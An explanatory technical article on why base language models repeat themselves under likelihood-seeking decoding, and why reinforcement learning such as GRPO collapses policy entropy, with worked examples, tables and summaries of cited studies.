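# Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning and repetition in pretrained language models: does either training create a preference for predictable behaviour?

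## How language models are trained and sampled, and how entropy is measured

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Its output can become very predictable in two situations. A base model, trained only to predict the next piece of existing text, may repeat itself when the software running it always looks for the most likely continuation. A model trained with reinforcement learning, which uses scored samples of the model's own output, may put nearly all its probability on a few continuations. In both cases the entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread, is low. Low entropy doesn't establish whether either kind of training creates a preference for predictable behaviour, meaning a disposition to choose predictable outcomes because they are predictable, even when that makes the model do worse on other goals.

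The two situations can look alike. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. A search for a high-probability continuation produced a sentence about a study from the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, then repeated the university's name over and over. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers to each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems from fully trained versions of Olmo 3, an open model family. By a measure of meaning, the 16 answers amounted to about 1.3 distinct ones. GPT-2 repeated itself within a single text, whereas each Olmo answer reads normally and the sameness is visible only when several are compared. Some of that sameness reflects competence,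 because each problem has one right answer.

### Learning to predict text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into next-token probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it.

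In pretraining, developers adjust the network's parameters to lower its log loss, the average surprise of the model at text it did not write. For a text of T tokens,

log loss = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Suppose a model gives three candidate tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the document continues with the most likely token, the loss at that step is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If it continues with the least likely, the loss is about 2.30. This loss penalises overconfidence. If the least likely token does follow one time in ten, lowering its probability below 0.1 adds more loss on those occasions than it removes on all the others.

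During training, the document also supplies every input, so the model predicts each token from the human author's text, whatever it predicted earlier. This is called teacher forcing. When the model generates text after training, the tokens it produces become its later inputs. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, describe how a model with a very small error at each step can still drift, because it continues from its own slightly wrong text.

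After pretraining, developers usually train the model with the same loss on prompts paired with good answers. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to respond to a question instead of just continuing the text.

### Turning probabilities into text

Generating text from a trained model requires a decoding rule. Pure sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token every time. Beam search, which produced the looping unicorn story, extends several partial texts in parallel to find one with a high total probability.

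Most practical rules lie between these extremes. Temperature sampling divides the scores by a number t before converting them to probabilities, so values of t below 1 sharpen the distribution. At t = 0.5, the example of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 becomes roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, then rescales them. With p = 0.9, the example loses its third token and the other two become 0.78 and 0.22. They cut the tail because pure sampling from GPT-2 gave incoherent text, since tens of thousands of very improbable tokens together held enough probability to disrupt a passage.

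### Reinforcement learning on sampled outputs

Reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it has just produced instead of on fixed documents. This makes it a form of on-policy training, where "policy" means the model as a chooser of outputs. The model generates answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure assigns each a number called the reward, and an optimiser changes the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model's choices affect what it is trained on. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that in the standard set-up, prompts come from a dataset and an answer has no effect on which prompt follows.

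The optimiser works from the advantage, which is how much better an answer scored than the average answer to the same prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, calculates it by taking a group of answers, subtracting the group's mean reward from each reward, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*). Suppose the model produces eight answers to a mathematics problem, and two are right (reward 1) and six are wrong (reward −1). The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight were right, every reward would equal the mean, and the problem would contribute nothing to learning.

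For each sampled token, the policy-gradient update then takes the parameter change that would make the token more probable and multiplies it by the advantage. A positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. GRPO normally gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so training on a correct solution also reinforces phrasing that had no bearing on its correctness.

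Two devices restrain the process. Clipping limits how far a batch of samples can move the model. The algorithm tracks the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the sample was drawn, and with a limit of 0.2 the push on a rewarded token stops once that ratio passes 1.2. The KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, acts over the whole run by subtracting from the reward a cost for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. For new probabilities P and reference probabilities Q the divergence is

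KL(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q).

This form of the penalty is large when the model shifts probability to outputs the reference model found improbable, and small when it concentrates probability on outputs the reference model already favoured. If the reference distribution is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the penalty is 0.36 for moving all the probability to the top token and 2.30 for moving it all to the bottom one. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models now leave the penalty out, partly because longer runs benefit from freer exploration. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples.

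Rewards mostly come from one of two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, developers train a reward model to predict those comparisons, and that model scores the answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead checks each answer, for example against a known solution or with software tests. RLVR is the main method behind reasoning models. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports that RLVR narrows a model's solutions to a training problem to a limited number of reasoning structures.

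### Entropy of tokens, answers and meanings

For a distribution with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, entropy is the average surprise:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. For the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the three terms are 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230, which sum to about 0.80 nats. Three equally likely options have an entropy of ln 3, about 1.10 nats, and a certain outcome has zero entropy. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options, about 2.2 for the first example.

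Token entropy is the result of applying the formula to a model's next-token probabilities. Policy entropy, which researchers track during reinforcement learning, is token entropy averaged over answers the model samples itself. It differs from log loss, which is measured on text written by other people. Cao and colleagues call a model calibrated when its entropy equals its log loss. They found that base models under pure sampling have too much entropy, and that the excess grows as the text gets longer. Prediction training therefore does not by itself make a model's samples unusually predictable.

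Whole-answer entropy is the entropy of the distribution over complete answers. By the chain rule, it equals the sum of the expected token entropies at each step, so a hundred steps averaging 0.80 nats give 80 nats, equivalent to about 5 × 10³⁴ equally likely answers. Because that is too many to list, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimate the total entropy from samples. They then divide by length and exponentiate to get what they call the branching factor, the effective number of choices per token. At the beginning of an answer, the branching factor could fall from 12 in a base model to 1.2 in its "aligned" counterpart, meaning one that has had instruction tuning or RLHF.

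Neither number measures how many different meanings a model might express. "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are different token sequences with the same meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed computing uncertainty over meanings. One implementation, in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), samples several answers, groups those that entail each other, and applies the entropy formula to the share of answers in each group.

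Token entropy can be high even when meaning varies little. For example, a model might continue a story with fifty free choices of wording, each among three equally likely options, but always end with a policeman telling the narrator how to reach the station. Token entropy would be 1.10 nats at each of those fifty points, the maximum for three options, and whole-answer entropy would be about 55 nats, but the entropy of what happens at the end would be zero.

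GPT-4 came fairly close to this when Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) had it continue a Kafka story 100 times at temperature 1 for *Echoes in AI*. In the original, a lost man asks a policeman the way, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. None of the continuations resembles that. In 50 of them the policeman recommends the second left, in 18 the second right, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark, all in varying words. Xu and colleagues counted plot elements and did not measure token entropy. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in both wording and meaning, and found the same pattern. On creative-writing prompts, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 scored higher than the base model for variety of wording (0.80 against 0.23), but its stories were closer to each other in meaning (an average distance of 0.20 against 0.54).

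Measures of similarity in meaning depend on how strictly they define a match and which baseline they use. Strict entailment would treat "second left" and "second right" as different endings, although a reader would call them the same. The Olmo stories that had become more similar in general meaning still tended to contradict one another in detail. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline and reported that different models converge on the same core ideas in different phrasing. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Some of the effect remained in their reanalysis, and they left open whether the hivemind is real.

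### Decoding rule, context and weights

A low entropy reading can come from the decoding rule, the context or the model's weights (its learned parameters). The decoding rule's effect is the easiest to see. With no change to the model, the same distribution has an entropy of 0.80 nats under pure sampling, 0.53 under nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, 0.35 at temperature 0.5, and zero under greedy decoding.

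| Decoding rule | Resulting probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.78, 0.22, 0 | 0.53 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Greedy | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

The decoding rule can even affect whether entropy seems to rise or fall as a model writes. Cao and colleagues sampled from the full distribution and saw entropy per token rise as base models wrote on, while Yang and colleagues used nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 and usually saw it fall. The studies also used different prompts, but the decoding rule probably accounts for a good part of the disagreement. Cao and colleagues suspect that rare tokens derail a text, and nucleus sampling removes most of those tokens. People outside a company may not know which rule applies to the output they are studying. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a comparison of 105 models, warns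 that providers do not reliably honour the sampling settings that users request.

Context can lower entropy even when the weights and decoding rule are fixed. For instance, repeating a phrase makes another repetition more probable. To isolate the effect of context, Yang and colleagues replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens of equal length. In both base and aligned models, the branching factor jumped, then declined again as the model conditioned on more of its own output. They also had a small aligned model supply single words to a much larger base model wherever the base model's confidence was low. A few such words, mostly near the start, were enough to lower the branching factor. The base model could evidently already produce low-entropy continuations when given the right opening.

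The remaining factor is the weights. With the decoding settings matched, Yang and colleagues found branching factors two to five times lower in aligned models than in their base versions. The weights may not explain the whole difference, because the aligned models received their prompts in a chat format and the base models did not. Karouzos and colleagues provide a check on the effect of context. When they suppressed the written reasoning of Olmo 3's reasoning model, its final answers stayed about as uniform as before, even though their context had changed considerably.

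Low entropy can come from training other than reinforcement learning. Averaged over 15 tasks, the Olmo reasoning model lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning during supervised fine-tuning on the output of two other models, and later reinforcement learning restored about 4 percentage points. Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of that variety.

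## Why pretrained models repeat themselves

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads. That sequence has a probability of only 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, but any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less likely. The coin still gives between 50 and 70 heads roughly 97% of the time, because there are so many mixed sequences. About 1.4 × 10²⁸ of them contain exactly 60 heads.

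Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A program that predicts it perfectly gives heads a probability of 0.6 before every flip. If the program draws each flip at random using that probability, its output looks just like the coin's. If it always picks the likelier side, it produces heads forever. The predictions are the same in both cases, so the repetition comes from choosing the likeliest output, not from a preference for repetition in the predictions.

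Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability–quality paradox in language generation*, used this coin to explain why very probable text tends to be bad. A run of 100 flips has an average surprise of 67.3 nats, and nearly all real runs fall close to that, but 100 heads has a surprise of only 51.1. They proposed that natural-sounding text likewise has a surprise close to the model's entropy, and they asked people to rate stories and summaries produced under several decoding rules. The worst-rated texts were mostly far more probable than average. Fewer than 5% of the texts were much less probable than average, so the ratings provide little evidence about text that is too surprising.

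The coin explains only part of what language models do. Its flips are independent, so a run of heads never makes the next head more likely. People almost never write the same sentence several times in a row, so a good model of their writing should give such a loop a low probability. Something else must explain why language models don't.

### Degeneration in GPT-2

Holtzman and colleagues called the problem degeneration, meaning text that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. They had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding rule. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, which expresses the average surprise per token as an effective number of options.

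| Source of text | Repetitive passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| 40 likeliest tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |

The same model weights produced every machine-written row. Greedy decoding produced loops in almost three-quarters of passages. Pure sampling produced them slightly less often than human writers did, and the sampled text had considerably higher perplexity under the model than human writing.

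Beam search looks less repetitive than greedy decoding partly because wider searches give shorter texts. With 64 or more candidates, GPT-2 Large usually stopped straight after the prompt. Each extra token lowers the text's probability, so a thorough search for the most likely text may well return no text, while a less thorough one can return a loop. Meister and colleagues mention that in machine translation, too, the most likely output is often the empty string.

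Holtzman and colleagues suggested that people avoid stating the obvious, which keeps human text from staying highly probable for long. They doubted that training larger models in the same way would fix the repetition. Their conjecture was about human writing and didn't explain how a loop starts inside the model.

### Self-reinforcement

Holtzman and colleagues had also noticed that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this systematically in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then gave it a context in which one sentence appeared up to 100 times. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of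 random tokens.

They tracked three quantities at each repeat:

- the average probability of the sentence's tokens
- the share of tokens that had become more probable than at their first appearance
- the "winner rate", the share that had become more probable and were now also the likeliest choice, so that greedy decoding would pick them

After a single repeat, more than 90% of tokens had become more probable, even in the random strings. All three quantities kept rising with further repeats and then levelled off. They rose faster and further for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding tends to write such sentences, and each copy it writes makes another more likely.

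Xu and colleagues describe this as a preference for repeating the previous sentence, but they measured only a rise in probability. The random strings make it hard to conclude that "preference" means anything more. They are unpredictable until the context has shown the pattern, and after that, copying is a good guess. A person who had seen the same meaningless line fifty times would also expect to see it again. Most of the measured tokens also fall in the middle of a sentence that has already begun to repeat, where copying would often be right in human text too. It is odd that the model starts the repeat at all, since consecutive repeated sentences make up only about 0.02% of Wikitext-103.

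Self-reinforcement persists after instruction tuning. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, repeated text up to 200 times in the contexts of eleven instruction-tuned models. By the end, the typical token in the loop had a probability above 0.997 in every model. They then asked whether a model could still escape the loop. The chance of another copy is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a sentence has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 0.99, the chance of one more copy is 82% and the chance of ten more is 13%. Under nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, however, a token with a probability of 0.9 or more becomes the only candidate. Once this is true of every token in the sentence, the loop can never end.

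In their tests, nucleus sampling at that setting locked between 71% and 100% of repeated passages, depending on the model, and pure sampling locked none. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues designed partly to prevent loops, therefore makes loops less likely to start but can also prevent the model from leaving one.

Pure sampling doesn't always prevent repetition either. Chen and Wang asked two models for structured output such as tables, logs and JSON records, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. At temperature 1 and with no tokens removed, Qwen3-4B still looped up to the limit in 24 of 360 attempts, while Llama-3.1-8B never did. Both models were instruction-tuned and the formats are naturally repetitive, so the result doesn't carry over directly to base models writing prose, but it does show that looping doesn't always require an extreme decoding rule.

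### Repetition in the training data

Self-reinforcement explains how a loop grows, but not why a model trained on human text tends to repeat itself. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in the training text. They measured repetition mainly as the share of two-word sequences in a passage that repeat an earlier one. They sorted each of five datasets by this measure, split it into six parts of equal length, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and greedy decoding amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

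Highly repetitive documents may differ from others in many ways, so this correlation could have another cause. Li and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on all of Wikitext-103. They trained a transformer, the usual design for a language model, which uses attention to draw information from earlier tokens. During training, they hid repeated phrases from attention with a probability of 0.6, so the model had to predict the next word without the hidden phrases. As a control, they trained another model with the same number of randomly chosen tokens hidden.

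| Training on Wikitext-103 | Repeated two-word sequences | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.05% | 21.98 |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.33% | 23.50 |
| Repeated phrases hidden | 9.78% | 28.26 |
| Human text, for comparison | 3.56% | – |

The effect was similar on court opinions, where repetition fell from 51.74% to 10.15%, and on general web text, where it fell from 73.96% to 25.24%.

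The last column suggests that models learn to copy because human text repeats itself. Hiding repeated phrases made the model noticeably worse at predicting human text. Li and colleagues classified 300 repetitions and found that about half were grammatical. The rest divided evenly between words tied to the article's subject and stock expressions such as "pair of". Hiding the earlier occurrence clearly lowered the probability of the subject words, but made little difference to predictions of grammatical words and stock expressions. An article about brigadier generals will mention them again, so a model that copies the term from earlier in the article has a lower log loss.

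Li and colleagues argue that self-reinforcement is a by-product of learning from these ordinary repetitions. The model trained with repeated phrases hidden still repeated an occasional phrase but didn't fall into endless loops. Li and colleagues also tested Xu and colleagues' remedy, which trains a model to lower the probability of artificially repeated sentences. Xu and colleagues had reported a large reduction in repetition, but in this comparison repetition fell only from 47.05% to 44.24%.

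This is good evidence that the training data matters, but it is less clear how. Hiding repeated phrases removes examples from which a model could learn to copy, and also blocks the attention it would use to copy them. The control hid the same number of tokens but harmed prediction much less, so some of the fall in repetition might come from a generally weaker use of context.

Later training can reduce repetition if the training data contains little of it. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a repetition score of 47.79%, which fell to 15.08% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, an instruction dataset with little repetition. Fine-tuning on instructions built from Wikitext-103 raised the score to 54.10%, so the instruction format can't explain the drop. In OPT, another model family, repetition fell as models grew to about 6.7 billion parameters, with diminishing gains after that. Loops became rarer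 as models grew and instruction data improved, but *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that they have returned in reasoning models.

### Copying circuits

Other researchers have looked for the parts of the network that do the copying. The best-known candidates are induction heads, a type of attention head (the units that carry out attention in a transformer). *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a text that contains "the cat sat on the mat" and later reaches "The cat". The head matches the second "cat" to the first, attends to the word that followed it, and raises the probability of "sat". This is useful in ordinary text and also lets a model pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt. When the text is stuck in a loop, the head finds a perfect match at every step.

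Researchers have also identified "repetition neurons", individual units that activate when text repeats. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which switching them off substantially reduced repetition. According to a survey, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), these neurons often amplify the copying signal from induction heads. Their position relative to induction heads seems to vary between models. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) reports that the two share some layers in Gemma-2B, but show no strong alignment in Pythia-2.8B or LLaMA-3.2-3B.

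Identical loops can have different causes, even within one model. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia-1.4B, a base model, the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences. Under greedy decoding, 82% of the continuations fell into a loop. Mahaut and Franzon then put each looping phrase twice in a fresh prompt, which made the model produce the same loop by copying the phrase from the prompt.

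When the loop arose after natural text, the model gave the looping tokens high probabilities from the first cycle. When the prompt consisted only of the repeated phrase, those probabilities started low and rose sharply around the second cycle. Mahaut and Franzon also estimated how far each attention head favoured the looping token over its strongest rival. Two heads contributed in both cases, but later in the natural one, perhaps because the loop had to produce a couple of copies before copying could take over. Many other heads contributed a little to the natural loops, whereas in the copied loops some heads favoured a different token. The researchers didn't switch heads off to confirm these estimates, but the results still count against treating every loop as the product of a single tendency.

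### Comparing models trained on the same text

If training data alone explained repetition, models of similar size trained on the same text should repeat themselves to a similar degree. Vera Zúñiga (2026) examined this in 17 existing models in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*. Each run starts with two random tokens, then repeatedly adds the model's most likely next token and drops the oldest one. Some runs reach a token that the model then repeats forever. Vera Zúñiga counted how many of each model's 96 runs ended this way.

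Several of the models had been trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Among them, 43% of starts ended on a self-repeating token in Pythia-160M, but only 5% did in GPT-Neo-125M, which is also a transformer. The figure was at least 36% in every Pythia model from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and at most about 5% in GPT-Neo models from 125 million to 2.7 billion. In six of these seven models the most common final token was a line break, but the models differed in whether they then predicted another line break.

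Models trained on the same text and similar in size can therefore still differ in whether they get stuck on this test. Something else in the weights makes the difference, but the census can't identify it, because the two families also differ in such things as training schedule, the order of the data and how they divide text into tokens. A comparison of finished models also can't overturn the experiment by Li and colleagues, who changed what a model learned from and observed the result. The two-token test is also very different from normal writing. Vera Zúñiga warns that nine tokens of preceding text can change a model's classification, and that nobody has established how the test relates to repetition in generated text.

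In the census, removing near-duplicate documents from the Pile barely changed the result for Pythia-410M (46% against 43%). This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the model went through much of the smaller corpus a second time, which put some repetition back. The census also examined a theory that loops form around words that many other words lead to. The final tokens did fit that description, but so do most common words, and the final tokens stood out from others of similar frequency in only 1 of 13 models.

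Training data and copying circuits are compatible explanations. Models learn to copy because copying helps predict human text, and the circuits are how they do it. The census suggests that models trained on the same text can learn different forms of copying.

### Why entropy rises under plain sampling

On average, a base model writing freely drifts away from loops. All of these explanations seem to imply that it should drift towards them, since each predictable sentence would make the next more predictable.

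Cao and colleagues studied this through entropy calibration, the match between a model's entropy (how unpredictable its own text is to it) and its log loss (how unpredictable human text is to it). The model's samples tend towards incoherence when entropy is higher than log loss, and towards repetition when it is lower.

They tested four families of base models, including Qwen2.5 at seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, short stories from Reddit and solutions to programming problems. Each model received 128 tokens of human text as context and continued for up to 1,024 tokens under pure sampling, with 5,000 examples per dataset. The models' log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but their entropy per token on their own samples kept rising.

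They explain the climb with a simple model of error. Human language contains a huge number of rare words and ideas, many of which appear only once in the training data. Suppose a model has a small chance q of producing one of these at any step, and that this error adds C nats to its entropy from then on. After t steps, its average entropy has risen by roughly q × t × C. If q is 1 in 1,000 and C is 3 nats, the average would be about 0.3 nats higher by the hundredth token.

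The same reasoning predicts how quickly larger models should improve. If the frequency of the item ranked i is proportional to 1/i^α, then the chance of producing an item seen only once in m training examples shrinks in proportion to m^(1/α − 1). For ordinary prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and extra data hardly helps. Rare items are less common in code, so models should improve faster on it. The measured exponents, which relate the gap between entropy and log loss to model size, broadly match these predictions.

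| Dataset | α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

With an exponent of −0.10, reducing the gap tenfold would take 10 billion times as much data. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are too few to confirm the theory, but the upward drift appeared in all four families.

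Pure sampling can produce loops, although the average sample does not tend toward them. Among Qwen2.5-14B's continuations of Wikipedia articles, the lowest-entropy ones were either repetitive, such as a numbered list of tropical storms, or word-for-word copies of training text. The highest-entropy ones were gibberish.

Lowering the temperature reduced entropy, and so did instruction tuning in most of the models. Both also increased log loss on human text, so the models became more predictable by covering less of what people write. The largest instruction-tuned models ended up with too little entropy. In Qwen2.5 the effect grew with size, but this didn't hold in every family. In Llama 3, instruction tuning seemed to make entropy even higher relative to log loss, which Cao and colleagues suspect was due to a technical fault with the tokenizer settings. Apart from Llama 3, the shift towards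 excessive predictability came after pretraining.

### Do loops show a liking for predictable text?

The same base model can loop under greedy decoding and drift into incoherence under pure sampling. Only the rule for choosing tokens differs, so the loops are no more evidence that the model prefers predictable text than the drift is evidence that it prefers surprising text.

Pure sampling is the fairer test of the two because it follows the model's own probabilities. A model that favoured predictable text for its own sake could give extra probability to tokens that lead to easily predicted continuations, which would tend to push its entropy below its log loss. In base models, entropy is instead higher than log loss.

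Cao and colleagues provide a formula for what such a tilt would look like, although they devised it for another purpose. They wanted to know whether a model's entropy could come down without increasing its log loss, and proved that it could if the model had an accurate forecast of the entropy of the text still to come. Their method gives each possible next token a weight of

exp[(1 + α) ln p(token) − α × (expected entropy of the text that follows)],

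and then rescales the weights to sum to one. Here α is an adjustable strength, unrelated to the α for word frequencies. When it is positive, tokens with more predictable continuations gain probability. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and the text after them has an expected entropy of 1 nat and 3 nats respectively. With α = 0.1, their probabilities become about 0.55 and 0.45.

The method is impractical to run but useful as a comparison. It chooses α to fit human text as well as possible, so it adds only as much tilt as improves that fit. A base model whose samples have too much entropy would need more weight on predictable continuations to match human writing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining has already given it an excessive preference for them. Whether training on fixed text could reward such a tilt at all is a separate question about teacher forcing.

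The drift in entropy doesn't rule out a weak preference for predictable text. Accumulating errors could outweigh such a preference, or it could operate only in certain contexts, and neither would be visible in average entropy. But the loops aren't evidence of a preference, since a decoding rule that selects likely tokens and a learned tendency to copy are enough to produce them.

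## Why reinforcement learning lowers entropy

Text sampled from a base model's full distribution has too much entropy. Reinforcement learning usually lowers entropy, often within a few dozen steps. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. Its policy entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply in the first 50 steps and soon came close to zero. The rewards in such runs depend on whether the final answer is right, not on how predictable the wording is. Entropy still falls, and the effect of a single update on a single distribution helps explain why.

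### The covariance rule

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain the fall with a formula that they adapted from a derivation by Jiacai Liu. It starts from the softmax function, which turns a model's scores z into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)).

If an update changes the scores by small amounts Δz, each probability changes by about

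Δp(v) ≈ p(v) × [Δz(v) − mean Δz],

where the mean weights each token by its probability. A token gains probability only if its score rises by more than this average. Because the changes in probability sum to zero, the change in entropy is about −Σ Δp(v) ln p(v). Substituting the expression for Δp gives

ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln p, Δz).

When the scores of already likely tokens rise most, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. The covariance is negative and entropy rises if the largest increases go to unlikely tokens instead.

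The derivation assumes a "tabular" softmax policy, which has a separate adjustable score for every token in every context. Real networks share parameters between contexts, so an update in one context also changes the scores in others. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it holds only for small steps.

The size of Δz depends on the form of the update. Under the natural policy gradient, each score changes by the learning rate η times the token's advantage A. This multiplies each probability by exp(ηA) and then rescales, and the rule becomes

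ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln p, A).

The plain policy gradient also multiplies each score change by the token's probability, so the scores of rare tokens change less and the entropy change becomes −η Cov(ln p, p × A).

An update that multiplies each probability by exp(0.5 × reward) and then rescales can lower or raise the entropy of the earlier distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which is about 0.80 nats. If the first token gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, its weight becomes 0.7 × 1.65, or 1.15. The weights now sum to 1.45, and dividing by that sum gives 0.79, 0.14 and 0.07. Entropy falls to 0.64 nats. If only the third token gets the reward, the probabilities become 0.66, 0.19 and 0.15, and entropy rises to 0.88 nats. With a reward of −1 instead, entropy rises in the first case and falls in the second.

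| Update | New probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Reward the likely first token | 0.79, 0.14, 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Reward the rare third token | 0.66, 0.19, 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Penalise the likely first token | 0.59, 0.28, 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Penalise the rare third token | 0.73, 0.21, 0.06 | 0.73 |

The rule predicts these changes well. For the reward on the first token, the covariance is 0.312, so the predicted change is −0.5 × 0.312 = −0.156 nats, and the actual change is −0.161. For the reward on the third token, the predicted change is +0.075 and the actual change is +0.077. In general, rewarding one token lowers entropy if the token's surprise is below the current entropy, which here means its probability is above about 0.45.

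A reward on the first token lowers entropy about twice as much as the same reward on the third token raises it. Under the plain policy gradient, with advantages measured from the average reward, the ratio is about three to one.

### Why likely tokens tend to have high advantage

If a token's reward were unrelated to its probability, the four cases would cancel out to first order. Hao and colleagues argue that entropy collapses because rewards for likely tokens and penalties for rare ones outweigh rewards for rare tokens and penalties for likely ones.

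The imbalance arises because a pretrained model's likely answers tend to be right on problems it can solve, so they earn the rewards. Cui and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no clipping, treating each whole answer as a single choice. The covariance was large and positive early on, when entropy fell fastest, and then settled at a lower positive level. It was higher on easy problems than on hard ones, where the model's likely answers were less reliably correct.

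Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) emphasise the role of positive advantages in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. Most sampled tokens are already likely, so rewarding them concentrates the distribution further, while penalising them spreads it out. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on tokens with positive advantages, its entropy fell to 0.015 nats. Its entropy was 0.88 nats after training only on tokens with negative advantages. This fits the covariance rule, although under that rule rewarding a sufficiently rare token raises entropy.

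A small share of tokens seems to account for much of the fall in entropy. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues gave each token a covariance score, which multiplies its log-probability's distance from the batch average by its advantage's distance from the batch average. The mean score was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. They then penalised changes to the highest-scoring tokens, at most 0.2% of the total. After entropy had levelled off in the ordinary run, it was more than ten times higher in the run with the penalty. Jin and colleagues tested Clip-Cov, a similar method that cancels the updates of some high-covariance tokens, against cancelling the updates of randomly chosen rewarded tokens. Random selection raised entropy from 0.018 to 0.058 nats, and Clip-Cov raised it to 0.21.

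However, the score poorly predicts how entropy changes at any particular token. Hao and colleagues point out that it compares tokens from very different contexts as though their distributions had the same entropy. In three models, its correlation with the measured change in each token's entropy was between roughly zero and 0.05. Their own estimate, which accounts for the entropy in each context, reached a correlation of about 0.4.

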